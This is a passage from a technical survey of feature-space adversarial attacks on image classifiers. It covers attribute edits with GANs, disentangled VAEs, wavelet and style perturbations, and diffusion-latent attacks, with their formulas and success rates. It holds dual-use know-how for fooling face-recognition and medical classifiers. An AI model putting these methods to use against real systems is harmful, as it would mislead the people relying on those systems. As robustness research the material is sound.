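They also derive a limit on what a few attributes can do in a much simpler setting. Suppose the victim is a linear classifier with a unit weight vector w. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with centres θ and −θ and spread σ. The attacker can add any combination of k fixed directions, as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. The chance that some allowed change makes the victim wrong is then at most

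exp( −(w·θ − k·s·ε)² / 2σ² ),

where s depends on the directions and the bracket must not be negative. A small k keeps this ceiling low. A larger k raises the ceiling, which permits a stronger attack without guaranteeing one. In a test on 10×10 digits with a small neural network, accuracy did fall as k grew.

Their comparison with pixel attacks is less useful. They let each pixel attack change a pixel value by up to 1.74 on a scale from −1 to 1, because that was the largest change their own attack had made. With a limit that loose, a pixel attack can replace most of the picture. The C&W attack reduced the victim model's accuracy to zero. PGD left it at 26.2 per cent, which probably has more to do with PGD's settings than with any advantage of attributes.

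Joshi and colleagues do not report asking people to classify the altered faces. This omission matters more for some attributes than for others. For example, if the attack adds a moustache to a woman's face, people might also classify the face as male, and the victim classifier would then not have made a mistake.

Coupling did cause them trouble when they trained the generator. They found that Fader Networks with several attributes had to be deeper and wider, and that training easily collapsed without careful tuning. They suspect this is because facial attributes are strongly coupled. In real photographs, for instance, hair and skin change together with age, so a network has few examples for learning one without the other. They avoided the problem by chaining single-attribute networks together. An attribute attack therefore needs a generator that has already been disentangled, and photographs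 with attribute labels to train it on.

### From one slider to a whole feature map

In *SemanticAdv*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019) took on the harder task of making a face-matching network accept an altered photograph of one person as a specific other person. They used 112×112-pixel pictures of 1,280 people from CelebA and edited them with StarGAN, an attribute editor they retrained on CelebA's labels. Each attack edits one of 17 attributes that shouldn't change who the person is, such as hair colour or an open mouth.

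The simplest version of their attack adjusts a single number, which sets how far the attribute moves from its old value to its new one. Against their main target, a 101-layer network, it succeeded on 0.08 per cent of faces, or one in 1,280. Its success rate against three other networks was at most 0.31 per cent.

The full method mixes the generator's internal features instead. Let F₀ be the feature map that StarGAN computes with the original attributes, and F₁ the map with one attribute changed. The attack decodes

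F = β ⊙ F₀ + (1 − β) ⊙ F₁,

where β has a separate value between 0 and 1 for every entry of the map. A smoothness penalty discourages neighbouring values of β from differing. This version succeeded on 100 per cent of faces.

The attacker has more numbers to adjust here than in a pixel attack, although the attribute determines the two ends between which each value can move. In StarGAN's standard design, the chosen layer has 256 channels of 28×28 for a picture of this size, so β has about 200,000 values, while the picture has 37,632 pixel values. Before the search over β, the best of the 17 attribute edits fooled the victim models on at most 0.31 per cent of faces.

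The number of values doesn't explain the success rate by itself either. Qiu and colleagues repeated the attack at different layers, with a stricter threshold that lets through one false match in 10,000. Three of these layers have maps of the same size in the standard design, but the attack succeeded on 59.5 per cent of faces at the earliest, 98.4 per cent at the next and 99.5 per cent at the last.

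At this threshold, the choice of attribute also matters. For every face, at least one of the 17 attributes worked. The average attribute worked on 76.6 per cent of faces, and all 17 worked on only 19.8 per cent. Attributes that affect colour or the whole face, such as pale skin, did better than local ones, such as an open mouth or arched eyebrows. An attacker who must use one particular attribute can therefore succeed on considerably fewer faces than one who can choose among all 17.

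Qiu and colleagues showed 77 people an original and an attacked picture for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. At the strictest matching threshold, people chose the attacked picture 39.1 per cent of the time when the attack was *SemanticAdv* and 30.3 per cent when it was C&W. At a looser threshold, they chose the *SemanticAdv* picture 45.4 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

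*SemanticAdv* also tested its pictures on Face++, a commercial face-matching service, without using the service's answers to adjust the attack. Face++ accepted 67.7 per cent of them as the target person, compared with 56.1 per cent for the best pixel attack. This result fits Guo and colleagues' description of latent-space attacks as often more transferable between models. However, the best pixel attack could change each pixel value by no more than 8 out of 255, while *SemanticAdv* had no such limit.

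### Attributes without attribute labels

A generator can learn separate factors without a list of attributes. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples via Feature Manipulation*, built on a type of VAE that penalises dependence between the numbers in its code, so that ideally each number controls one visible property. They also trained a classifier to strip out whatever identifies the class, which leaves properties that all classes share, such as stroke thickness. The attack changes one or a few of these numbers. For example, altering the stroke thickness of a 7 makes the victim model label it a 1.

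This removes the need for attribute labels, but it still requires class labels, and someone has to look at the decoded images to learn what each number controls. A stronger penalty separates the factors better but makes the decoder less accurate, so Wang and colleagues trained an extra GAN to sharpen the images.

They found that 20 numbers captured most of what matters in a handwritten digit but not in a face, so for faces they replaced the short code with a set of feature maps. *Defending Adversarial Attacks via Semantic Feature Manipulation* (2020) detects and repairs attacked images with similar codes, and uses feature maps for 128×128 faces. It scales all the entries of one map together, so each map still counts as a single factor.

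This gives some support to Chen and colleagues' claim, which appeared in the same month, that complicated pictures need too many features. But Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the variety of faces as well as the number of features. 28×28 digits and 128×128 faces differ in both respects, and a set of very varied small pictures might cause the same difficulty.

Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020), in *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, used another disentangled VAE but changed the whole code. They mixed in the typical code of the class that a separate classifier ranked second. The attack succeeded on about 50 per cent of MNIST digits, 80 per cent of house numbers and 46 per cent of CelebA faces. The MNIST figure comes from a setting that seems to give the original code no weight, in which case little of the original digit would survive.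 Disentangling the code evidently doesn't preserve the label if the attacker changes every factor.

More recent attacks take their directions from an existing generator instead of training a special code. For example, Pérez and colleagues used five StyleGAN directions, and *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) uses single style channels.

### One part of the picture

If an attacker can alter only a small part of a photograph, away from the main object, the correct label stays the same. A photograph of a bee still shows a bee, so people don't need to vote on the label. Limiting an attack to certain attributes doesn't guarantee this. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used BigGAN to make region-limited attacks on ImageNet classifiers and find out which visible features a classifier wrongly associates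 with a class.

They tested four variants, all of which change the activations inside the generator.

| Variant | What the attacker can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A generated square covering 1/16 of the picture | All other pixels |
| Region | A square block covering 1/8 of a layer, through all its channels | The rest of the layer |
| Generalized patch | The pixels that a region attack altered most, pasted onto another picture | All other pixels |
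| Channel | A quarter of a layer's channels, at every position | The other channels |

To make a generalized patch, Casper and colleagues subtract the original image from the attacked one, blur the difference and keep the 10% of pixels with the largest values. The patch can have any shape, and the attacker can paste it anywhere.

In the patch variant, the attacker still has the full set of features, because the whole generator is available to draw the square and the limit applies to the finished picture. The region variant applies the limit inside the generator. Later convolutions then spread the change somewhat beyond the square, so the rest of the picture stays only approximately the same.

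These attacks also have to work on many pictures, so the search minimises the average loss over random photographs, positions and distortions such as blur and rotation. A further term discourages fine noise. Optional terms push the patch to look realistic and to resemble some class other than the target.

Casper and colleagues compared the full method with six reduced versions, including an ordinary pixel patch with no generator and no disguise terms. For each version, they collected 250 patches that ResNet-50 did not assign to the target class when tested on the patch alone. They pasted each patch into 100 photographs and averaged the network's confidence in the target class. The pixel patches produced the lowest average confidence of the seven versions. Shrunken photographs of the target class, pasted in the same way, produced an average confidence of only 0.0024.

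The pixel patches did worst, which is surprising because pixel optimisation can produce any patch that BigGAN can. The pixel search must have stopped at poorer patches, or at patches that worked less well on new photographs. This is some of the clearest evidence that working through a generator can make a search easier, even though the generator can't produce most images. The disguise filter may also have affected the comparison, because it removed a different share of each method's patches.

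For the printed test, they made 100 more patches and chose the ten with the highest average confidence. They photographed each patch beside each of nine household objects, including a banana and a toaster, all of which the network had classified correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photographs, the network's mean confidence in the target class was 0.312, more than half of what the same patches achieved on screen. The standard deviation was 0.318, about as large as the mean, which suggests that the attack worked very well in some photographs and hardly at all in many others. These results cover only the best tenth of the patches, and they did not test pixel patches in the same way.

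The channel variant shows that which part of a layer an attack can change may matter more than how much of it. The attack can change twice as large a share of the layer as in the region variant. Casper and colleagues very easily found changes that worked on a single picture, but had difficulty finding one that worked on every picture. They settled for changes that work on generated pictures of one class, and these mostly alter texture. A plausible reason for the difficulty is that a region attack inserts a new object, which looks much the same in any scene, while a change to some channels alters what is already there, so its effect depends on the original picture.

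The generated patches also gave useful hints about the network. Patches that made it classify bees as flies contained coloured circles, so the experimenters pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. ResNet-50 had classified the original picture as a bee with 55 per cent confidence, and it classified the altered one as a fly with 97 per cent confidence. When a patch has to be universal, robust and disguised at once, attacks succeed less often, and somebody has to spend time sorting through the results.

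### Fine detail

In *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021) kept the coarse content of a photograph and attacked only its fine detail. They work at the same university as Chen and colleagues and also blame a "coupling phenomenon" for the small images in earlier attacks, along with the generators' limited ability.

Their method first splits the picture with a wavelet transform. In the simplest kind, the Haar transform, each 2×2 block of values a, b, c, d becomes one low-frequency number, (a + b + c + d)/2, and three high-frequency numbers, which record the differences across, down and along the diagonal. The four numbers determine the block exactly. An encoder then compresses the high-frequency numbers into a code z, and the attack looks for a change ζ that maximises

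L( f( W⁻¹( dec(z + ζ) ) ) ), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3.

Here dec is the decoder, and W⁻¹ reconstructs the image using the original low-frequency coefficients. With one level of the transform, three quarters of the wavelet coefficients can change. Xiang and colleagues don't give the length of the code.

With an orthogonal transform such as Haar, the split removes any overlap between changes to the fine detail and changes to the coarse content. But the method does nothing to stop the features inside the code z from overlapping with one another.

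The wavelet attack succeeded on between 91.0 and 99.9 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, depending on the model attacked. PGD did about as well. The wavelet attack's success rate was 98.4 per cent on ResNet-152 and 91.0 per cent on Inception-ResNet, compared with 98.2 and 96.0 per cent for PGD. Xiang and colleagues also scored the images with LPIPS and with FID, which compares two sets of images by their statistics inside a classifier. On ResNet-152, the wavelet attack scored 99.94 for LPIPS and 99.70 for FID, where 100 is best, and PGD scored 99.95 and 99.54. The study did not have people judge the images.

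The method assumes that people are insensitive to fine detail. Sen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because their participants noticed noise much sooner than a loss of contrast.

Restricting an attack to fine detail is also a poor fit for pictures much larger than the victim model's input, because they have to be shrunk first. With one level of the Haar transform, every 2×2 block keeps its average, so halving the picture's width and height by averaging these blocks would erase the attack. More levels would allow coarser changes, which would survive more shrinking. Xiang and colleagues don't test resizing or any other defence. AIEF's changes were mostly smooth, so shrinking would remove less of them.

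### Style statistics

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, left the layout of a picture alone and changed its style. They pass the photograph through the first layers of VGG-19, a standard classifier, and obtain a set of feature maps B. For each channel c they compute the mean μ and replace B with

e^s · (B − μ) + e^m · μ.

The attacker chooses s and m separately for each channel. Changing s stretches or flattens the map, and changing m shifts its average, but the high and low points stay in the same places. StyleGAN's style numbers control the same two properties. In most experiments, both factors were limited to between 1/1.5 and 1.5. A decoder then turns the altered maps back into a picture.

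On ImageNet, the attack uses a VGG-19 layer with 512 channels, and the attacker controls 1,024 numbers, two per channel. The layer's full set of feature maps for a 224×224 image has about 400,000. In a second, even narrower version, the attacker supplies a few images as style examples and adjusts only the proportions in which their statistics are mixed.

Xu and colleagues trained the decoder on pairs of images from the same class and treated whatever differed within a pair as style. This again depends on class labels. It also defines style loosely, since two photographs of spaniels differ in pose and background as well as in colour and sharpness.

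The restriction hardly weakened the attack. The table shows the accuracy of classifiers that somebody had trained to resist pixel attacks.

| Defence and dataset | No attack | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' training, CIFAR-10 | 77.84% | 41.43% | 7.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.97% | 54.02% | 8.64% |
| Adaption, SVHN | 84.84% | 52.84% | 2.56% |
| Feature denoising, ImageNet, untargeted | 61.25% | 12.50% | 1.25% |
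| Feature denoising, ImageNet, targeted | 61.25% | 42.60% | 11.41% |

The style attack changes pixels much more than PGD does. In the untargeted ImageNet attack, the average 2-norm distance was 54.9 for the style attack and 9.2 for PGD, with pixel values from 0 to 1. If the pictures were 224×224, 54.9 corresponds to an RMSD of about 62 by Chen and colleagues' formula, nearly five times AIEF's distortion on faces. Most of the distance comes from the decoder, since encoding and decoding a picture without changing its style already gives a distance of 44.7. Khine and colleagues' correction for inversion error might remove much of this.

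People noticed the changes far less than these distances suggest. Xu and colleagues showed 110 people pairs of pictures for three seconds each and asked which was real. People picked the attacked picture 41.9 per cent of the time on average, though this includes weak attacks and pictures with no change of style. When the factors could reach 1.25, people picked the attacked picture 46.0 per cent of the time and ResNet-50's accuracy was 14 per cent. At 1.5, the strength used in the untargeted attacks above, the figures were 35.8 and 5 per cent.

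Xu and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether a smaller set of features helps. They rebuilt an older attack, which can change the whole internal representation, on the same networks as their own style attack. Both attacks fooled ResNet-50 every time, but people preferred the style attack's pictures in 73 per cent of comparisons. The older attack could in principle have made the same style changes, but it apparently made changes that damaged the content, which isn't possible when only the 1,024 style numbers can change. The older attack came without settings for ImageNet, so Xu and colleagues had to choose them, and better settings might have improved its pictures.

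## Do attacks built on diffusion models still meet this limit?

Attacks built on diffusion models usually change thousands of latent values at once, without learning weights or choosing a small set of styles. Most of them succeed, and some leave the picture in good condition, which suggests that having many coupled features is not enough to stop a feature-space attack. But the main experiments use pictures of 224×224 or 256×256 pixels, so they are better evidence about the number of features than about high resolution.

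### How a latent diffusion model works

Most of these attacks use Stable Diffusion, which has two main parts. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a code with an eighth of its width and height and four numbers at each position. A 512×512 picture becomes 4×64×64 = 16,384 numbers, compared with 9,216 in StyleGAN's W+ code. The other part is a denoiser, a network that predicts the noise in a noisy code. Training mixes the code z₀ of a real picture with random noise ε,

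zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε,

where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t increases.

To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. In the DDIM method, each step estimates the clean code and then puts back a smaller amount of the predicted noise ε̂:

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

zₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · ẑ₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

The decoder turns the final code into pixels. A text prompt, such as the name of an animal, guides the denoiser throughout.

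DDIM steps involve no randomness, so an attacker can run them approximately backwards from the code of a photograph. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025), which introduces the APA attack, describes this inversion as the usual starting point for editing a real picture.

The latent code has one number for every 48 pixel values, so it grows in proportion to the image. At 224×224 pixels, it has only 3,136 numbers, about a third as many as W+.

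### Changing the latent after inversion

DiffAttack is one of the earliest diffusion attacks and still a common baseline. Chen, Chen and colleagues designed it as a transfer attack in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023). The attacker computes gradients through a surrogate classifier and hopes the finished image also fools other models.

1. Encode the photograph and run the last 5 of 20 denoising steps backwards.
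2. Adjust the input that represents an empty prompt until denoising reproduces the photograph well.
3. Denoise the code, decode it and give the picture to the surrogate.
4. Send the gradient back through the decoder and all five steps, and update the noisy code. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 30 iterations.

The loss has three terms. The first raises the surrogate's classification loss. The second uses the denoiser's cross-attention maps, which link parts of the picture to the class name, and spreads that attention evenly over the picture. The third keeps the self-attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to one another, close to their original values. This third term acts on the code, so it can discourage combinations of features that change the picture's structure, even though the loss has no pixel term.

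Chen, Chen and colleagues tested DiffAttack on eleven classifiers, whose accuracy on the original pictures averaged 89.4 per cent. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack reduced the average accuracy of the other ten to 39.2 per cent, slightly below the 40.9 per cent for the best pixel attack. Its FID, for which lower is better, was 62.6, compared with 79.8 for that pixel attack and 57.8 for the original pictures. DiffAttack was less reliable with Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The other models still averaged 65.4 per cent accuracy, and Inception-v3 itself classified 13.9 per cent of the pictures correctly.

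In one test, inverting ten steps instead of five raised the FID from 66.7 to 97.9 although the code was the same length, so distortion does not depend only on the number of features. A change to a noisier code passes through more denoising steps. The early steps set the layout and the later ones add detail, so choosing how far to invert is similar to choosing which StyleGAN layers to change.

The Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack (ACA), which Zhaoyu Chen and colleagues also published in 2023, optimises a Stable Diffusion latent too. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) treats this approach as one of four families of diffusion attacks on classifiers. It also lists versions that attack face recognition, including one that transfers make-up.

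### Guiding the denoising steps

Instead of repeatedly revising one noisy code, an attacker can push the code a little at every denoising step. AdvDiff does this with gradients for the wrong class, as *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes. A general form of the guided step, which Chen, Cheng and colleagues take from earlier work, replaces the usual mean μ with

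μ + (c/T) · Σ · g.

Here g is the gradient of the victim's log-probability for the wrong class, computed on the current estimate of the clean picture. Σ is the variance of the step, T is the number of steps, and c sets the strength. The formula comes from multiplying two probability distributions. One gives higher probability to pictures the victim puts in the wrong class, and the other to pictures close to the original.

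The query-only attack by Chen, Cheng and colleagues estimates g from the victim's probabilities. It updates the inverted code once at the start and again after each of the last five steps, using up to 60 or 120 queries each time. Each round of updates can change each latent value by at most 0.1.

With 360 queries, spreading them over the denoising steps reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 21.8 per cent, while using them all on the starting code reduced it to 34.5 per cent. Spreading them also took 6.4 seconds per picture instead of 39.8, because attacking only the starting code requires running the remaining denoising steps to test each candidate. The comparison isn't quite equal, since the spread-out attack gets a new allowance of 0.1 at every step. Its pictures were also slightly further from the originals.

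The strongest version estimates each gradient from 30 random directions. With 3,136 features, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.10, by the formula given earlier. The attack still works because it uses only the sign of each entry in the estimate and moves every latent number by the same amount. With d features, the length of this move grows as √d while the cosine falls as roughly 1/√d, so for a gradient of a given length, the expected gain is about the same regardless of the number of features. The longer move may distort the picture more, so using equal steps doesn't remove the problem that the AIEF paper described.

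### Changing the text condition

The attacker can also change the numbers that represent the prompt and leave the image's latent code unchanged. Chen, Chen and colleagues tried this while developing DiffAttack and found that the resulting attacks transferred poorly to other models.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested changes to the prompt and to the picture's code separately. Searching near the original prompt left ResNet-50 with 67.9 per cent accuracy, changing the picture's code left it with 20.8 per cent, and doing both left it with 13.9 per cent. Stable Diffusion 2.0 represents the prompt with 77 × 1,024 numbers, about 25 times as many as it uses for the code of a 224×224 picture, so having more numbers to change doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. But their search took only one small step in the prompt for each denoising step, and a longer search might do better.

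Their other method takes the victim model's second-most-likely class and adds that class's name as another prompt. This hardly worked by itself, leaving ResNet-50 with 85.2 per cent accuracy. Combined with changes to the code, at its stronger setting and with 120 queries per step, it reduced the average accuracy across eleven victim models from 12.1 to 6.1 per cent and raised the FID from 59.6 to 67.4.

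A small artificial example suggests why guidance towards the second-choice class helps. It replaces images with points drawn from three overlapping clouds, one for each class. When the attack changed only the points, every denoising step pulled them back towards their original class, and the attack succeeded in 10 of 100 runs. With guidance added, it succeeded in all 100.

### How the attacks compare

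The table shows results from Chen, Cheng and colleagues for the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures and eleven victim models. The times are for ResNet-50 on an NVIDIA L40 GPU. Lower values are better for the attacker in every column.

| Attack | Victims' accuracy | FID | LPIPS | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.143 | 18.3 |
| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 0.386 | 115.3 |
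| APA, version SG | 28.0% | 65.2 | 0.250 | 87.3 |
| APA, version GC | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 | 82.9 |
| Query-only, 720 queries | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 | 12.2 |

The query-only attack has the best value in every column, but it used 720 query results from each victim model, whereas the others relied on surrogates. Its advantage may therefore come more from the extra information than from how it changes the latent. It also reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained classifiers from 83.2 to 9.6 per cent.

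All of these attacks change codes with thousands of numbers, yet their LPIPS distances range from 0.107 to 0.386, so the number of features can't explain that range.

### Perturbing the autoencoder's code

These attacks don't need the diffusion model's denoiser. *Latent Transfer Attack*, published in March 2026 by Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, uses only the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion 1.5. It encodes a 256×256 image as 4×32×32 = 4,096 numbers and adjusts all of them with Adam for 150 steps.

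At each step, the attack averages the surrogate's loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the image, so that the result doesn't depend on one way of preparing the input. A penalty discourages pixel changes above 16/255. Every ten steps, the attack also blurs its change to the code with a 3×3 filter.

The paper reports average success rates that include the surrogate itself. The averages below leave it out and cover the other eight models.

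| Surrogate | Latent Transfer Attack | Best pixel attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 82.2% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 91.5% | 89.4% | 56.1% |
| VGG-16 | 98.3% | 76.7% | 61.8% |

The largest gains were on vision transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches and differ considerably from the surrogates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack fooled four such models 86.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 72.8 per cent for the best pixel attack. It also beat every pixel attack against five defences, including three meant to clean the picture before classifying it.

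Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which they say tends to turn small latent changes into smooth, low-frequency pixel changes that different models respond to in similar ways. In 100 pictures, the attack's changes did contain relatively less fine detail than those of the pixel attacks. But the attack also blurs its latent change and averages over resized pictures, so these measurements don't isolate the decoder's effect.

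The test with parts of the method removed complicates the explanation further. The typical pixel changes below, on a scale from 0 to 255, are calculated from the paper's average PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel error.

| Version, ResNet-50 surrogate | Success | Typical pixel change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode and decode only | 10.2% | 12.8 | 0.118 |
| Latent search alone | 96.8% | 25.9 | 0.369 |
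| Latent search with blurring | 82.0% | 18.1 | 0.204 |
| Full method without blurring | 98.2% | 26.2 | 0.381 |
| Full method | 89.9% | 19.7 | 0.235 |

Blurring the latent change reduced the attack's success rate, whereas it should have helped if smoothness were the whole reason for the transfer. Some of the attack's strength must come from sharper differences between neighbouring parts of the latent code, or from larger changes.

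These results partly support the AIEF paper's description of the difficulty. A plain search over all 4,096 features fools most models easily but distorts the picture badly, and restricting how the features change removes much of the distortion. But this restriction, blurring, doesn't have to be learned, and it acts on neighbouring features together, which separate weights can't do. The plain search was also bound to distort the picture more than necessary, because it had no image loss and continued for all 150 steps even after the surrogate misclassified the image.

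The changes are also larger than the 16/255 limit allows. The average PSNR was 22.26, but it would have been at least 24.05 if every pixel had stayed within the limit. Raising the limit from 4/255 to 32/255 hardly affected the success rate, so the penalty was evidently too weak to enforce the limit.

### Reconstruction error

In *Latent Transfer Attack*, encoding and decoding an image without attacking it produces about 42 per cent as much squared pixel error as the full attack does. Khine and colleagues' correction for encoding and decoding errors could remove much of the error from this step.

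Inverting the denoising steps adds its own error. Among the query-only attacks, SimBA with 360 queries changed the code so little that the victim models still classified 79.6 per cent of the images correctly. Yet its typical pixel change was about 15, compared with 17.5 for the method that reduced accuracy to 21.3 per cent. Most of the stronger attack's pixel error therefore probably comes from reconstruction rather than from the changes that fool the victim models.

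### Memory and time

Sending a gradient back through several denoising steps normally means keeping the intermediate results of every step in memory. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *IDATA* that the memory needed by earlier diffusion attacks grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Their own attack goes back through 20 of 50 steps, which would take 37.9 GB if it kept all the intermediate results.

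They reduced this to 13.1 GB by making each step exactly reversible. The method keeps two copies of the code, x and y, and updates them in turn:

u = a·x + b·ε̂(y)

v = a·y + b·ε̂(u)

x′ = p·u + (1 − p)·v

y′ = p·v + (1 − p)·x′

Here a and b come from the noise schedule, and p is 0.93. Every line changes one copy using only the other, so the computer can undo the four lines in reverse order to recover the earlier codes when needed. This leaves the success rate almost unchanged, at 67.3 per cent instead of 67.1.

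Pan and colleagues also applied the Haar transform to the latent and allowed changes only in its low-frequency quarter. Xiang and colleagues did the opposite, changing only the fine detail of the picture. With the reversible steps, the restriction lowered the LPIPS distance from 0.159 to 0.138, but also the success rate from 67.3 to 65.0 per cent. A weaker attack on the full latent might give the same trade-off, so the result doesn't show that the excluded features were harmful.

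Memory could become a serious obstacle with larger images. A 512×512 image has about five times as many latent positions as the 224×224 images that Pan and colleagues used. If the stored results grew in the same proportion, the ordinary method would need well over 150 GB for 20 steps. Using reversible steps or recomputing some results instead of storing them avoids most of this memory use, though both take more computation. A query-only attack doesn't have this problem because it never sends gradients through the denoiser.

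These attacks are also slower than pixel attacks. On a V100 processor, *Latent Transfer Attack* took 38 seconds per picture and DiffAttack took 68 seconds, while the fastest pixel attack took about half a second.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 normally produces 512×512 pictures or larger, so the small pictures in these experiments don't reflect a limit of the generator. The test pictures were 299×299, a size Stable Diffusion can't handle, so Chen, Chen and colleagues reduced them to 224×224. Later attacks did the same, which also suits the many victim models that take 224×224 inputs.

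### Does the picture still show the same thing?

The more freely an attack redraws the picture, the more likely it is to change the correct label. In Chen, Cheng and colleagues' examples, ACA adds a second aircraft to one picture and redraws the surroundings of a tank and a van. Their own method clearly risks changing the label too, because it prompts the generator with the second-choice class, which can add features of the wrong answer. They mention these unwanted changes and measure image quality with several formulas, but they didn't ask people to label the results.

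FID can't detect this problem. If an attack turned every goldfinch into a perfect bald eagle, the pictures would still look like real photographs as a group and could get a good score. LPIPS would register a large change in each picture but wouldn't show whether the label had changed.

*Latent Transfer Attack* reports a small study in which eight people judged whether pictures were original or modified, with 50 pictures from each of several sources. They judged 91.5 per cent of the unaltered pictures to be original, compared with 57.0 per cent for DiffAttack and 19.0 per cent for the new attack. The figures for the two pixel attacks were 11.5 and 19.2 per cent, so smooth changes were about as easy to spot as pixel noise in this case. The participants didn't say what the pictures showed, so we can't tell from the study how many labels had changed.

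Ordinary viewers can't always judge whether an attack has changed what an image shows. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes an attack that lowered the accuracy of three disease classifiers more than PGD or C&W did, while keeping the main anatomy intact. In one example, the classifier's prediction changed from effusion (fluid around the lungs) to emphysema, but only a specialist could judge whether the altered X-ray still showed an effusion.

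### Overlap in diffusion latents

Coupling may not get much worse at higher resolution, because the autoencoder's decoder is mostly convolutional. Each latent feature mainly affects an 8×8 block of pixels and the blocks nearby. Doubling the picture's width and height quadruples the number of features, but each feature still has about the same number of close neighbours. Most entries of the image-cost matrix M should therefore be near zero, however large the picture is.

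This argument is weaker for attacks that go through the denoiser, because its attention layers let every part of the code influence every other part. Noisier codes pass through these layers more times, which may be one reason DiffAttack distorted pictures much more after ten inverted steps than after five.

Direct measurements of entanglement are scarce. Lobashev and colleagues studied only two-dimensional slices of Stable Diffusion's latent space, which can't show how thousands of features overlap. They also describe earlier work in which Park and colleagues used the Jacobian of the denoiser's internal features to find a set of latent directions. These directions don't overlap in their effects on those internal features, but they may still overlap in their effects on the pixels. Comparing an attack that searches along such directions with a plain gradient search at several image sizes would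 test the coupling explanation much more directly than the success rates do.
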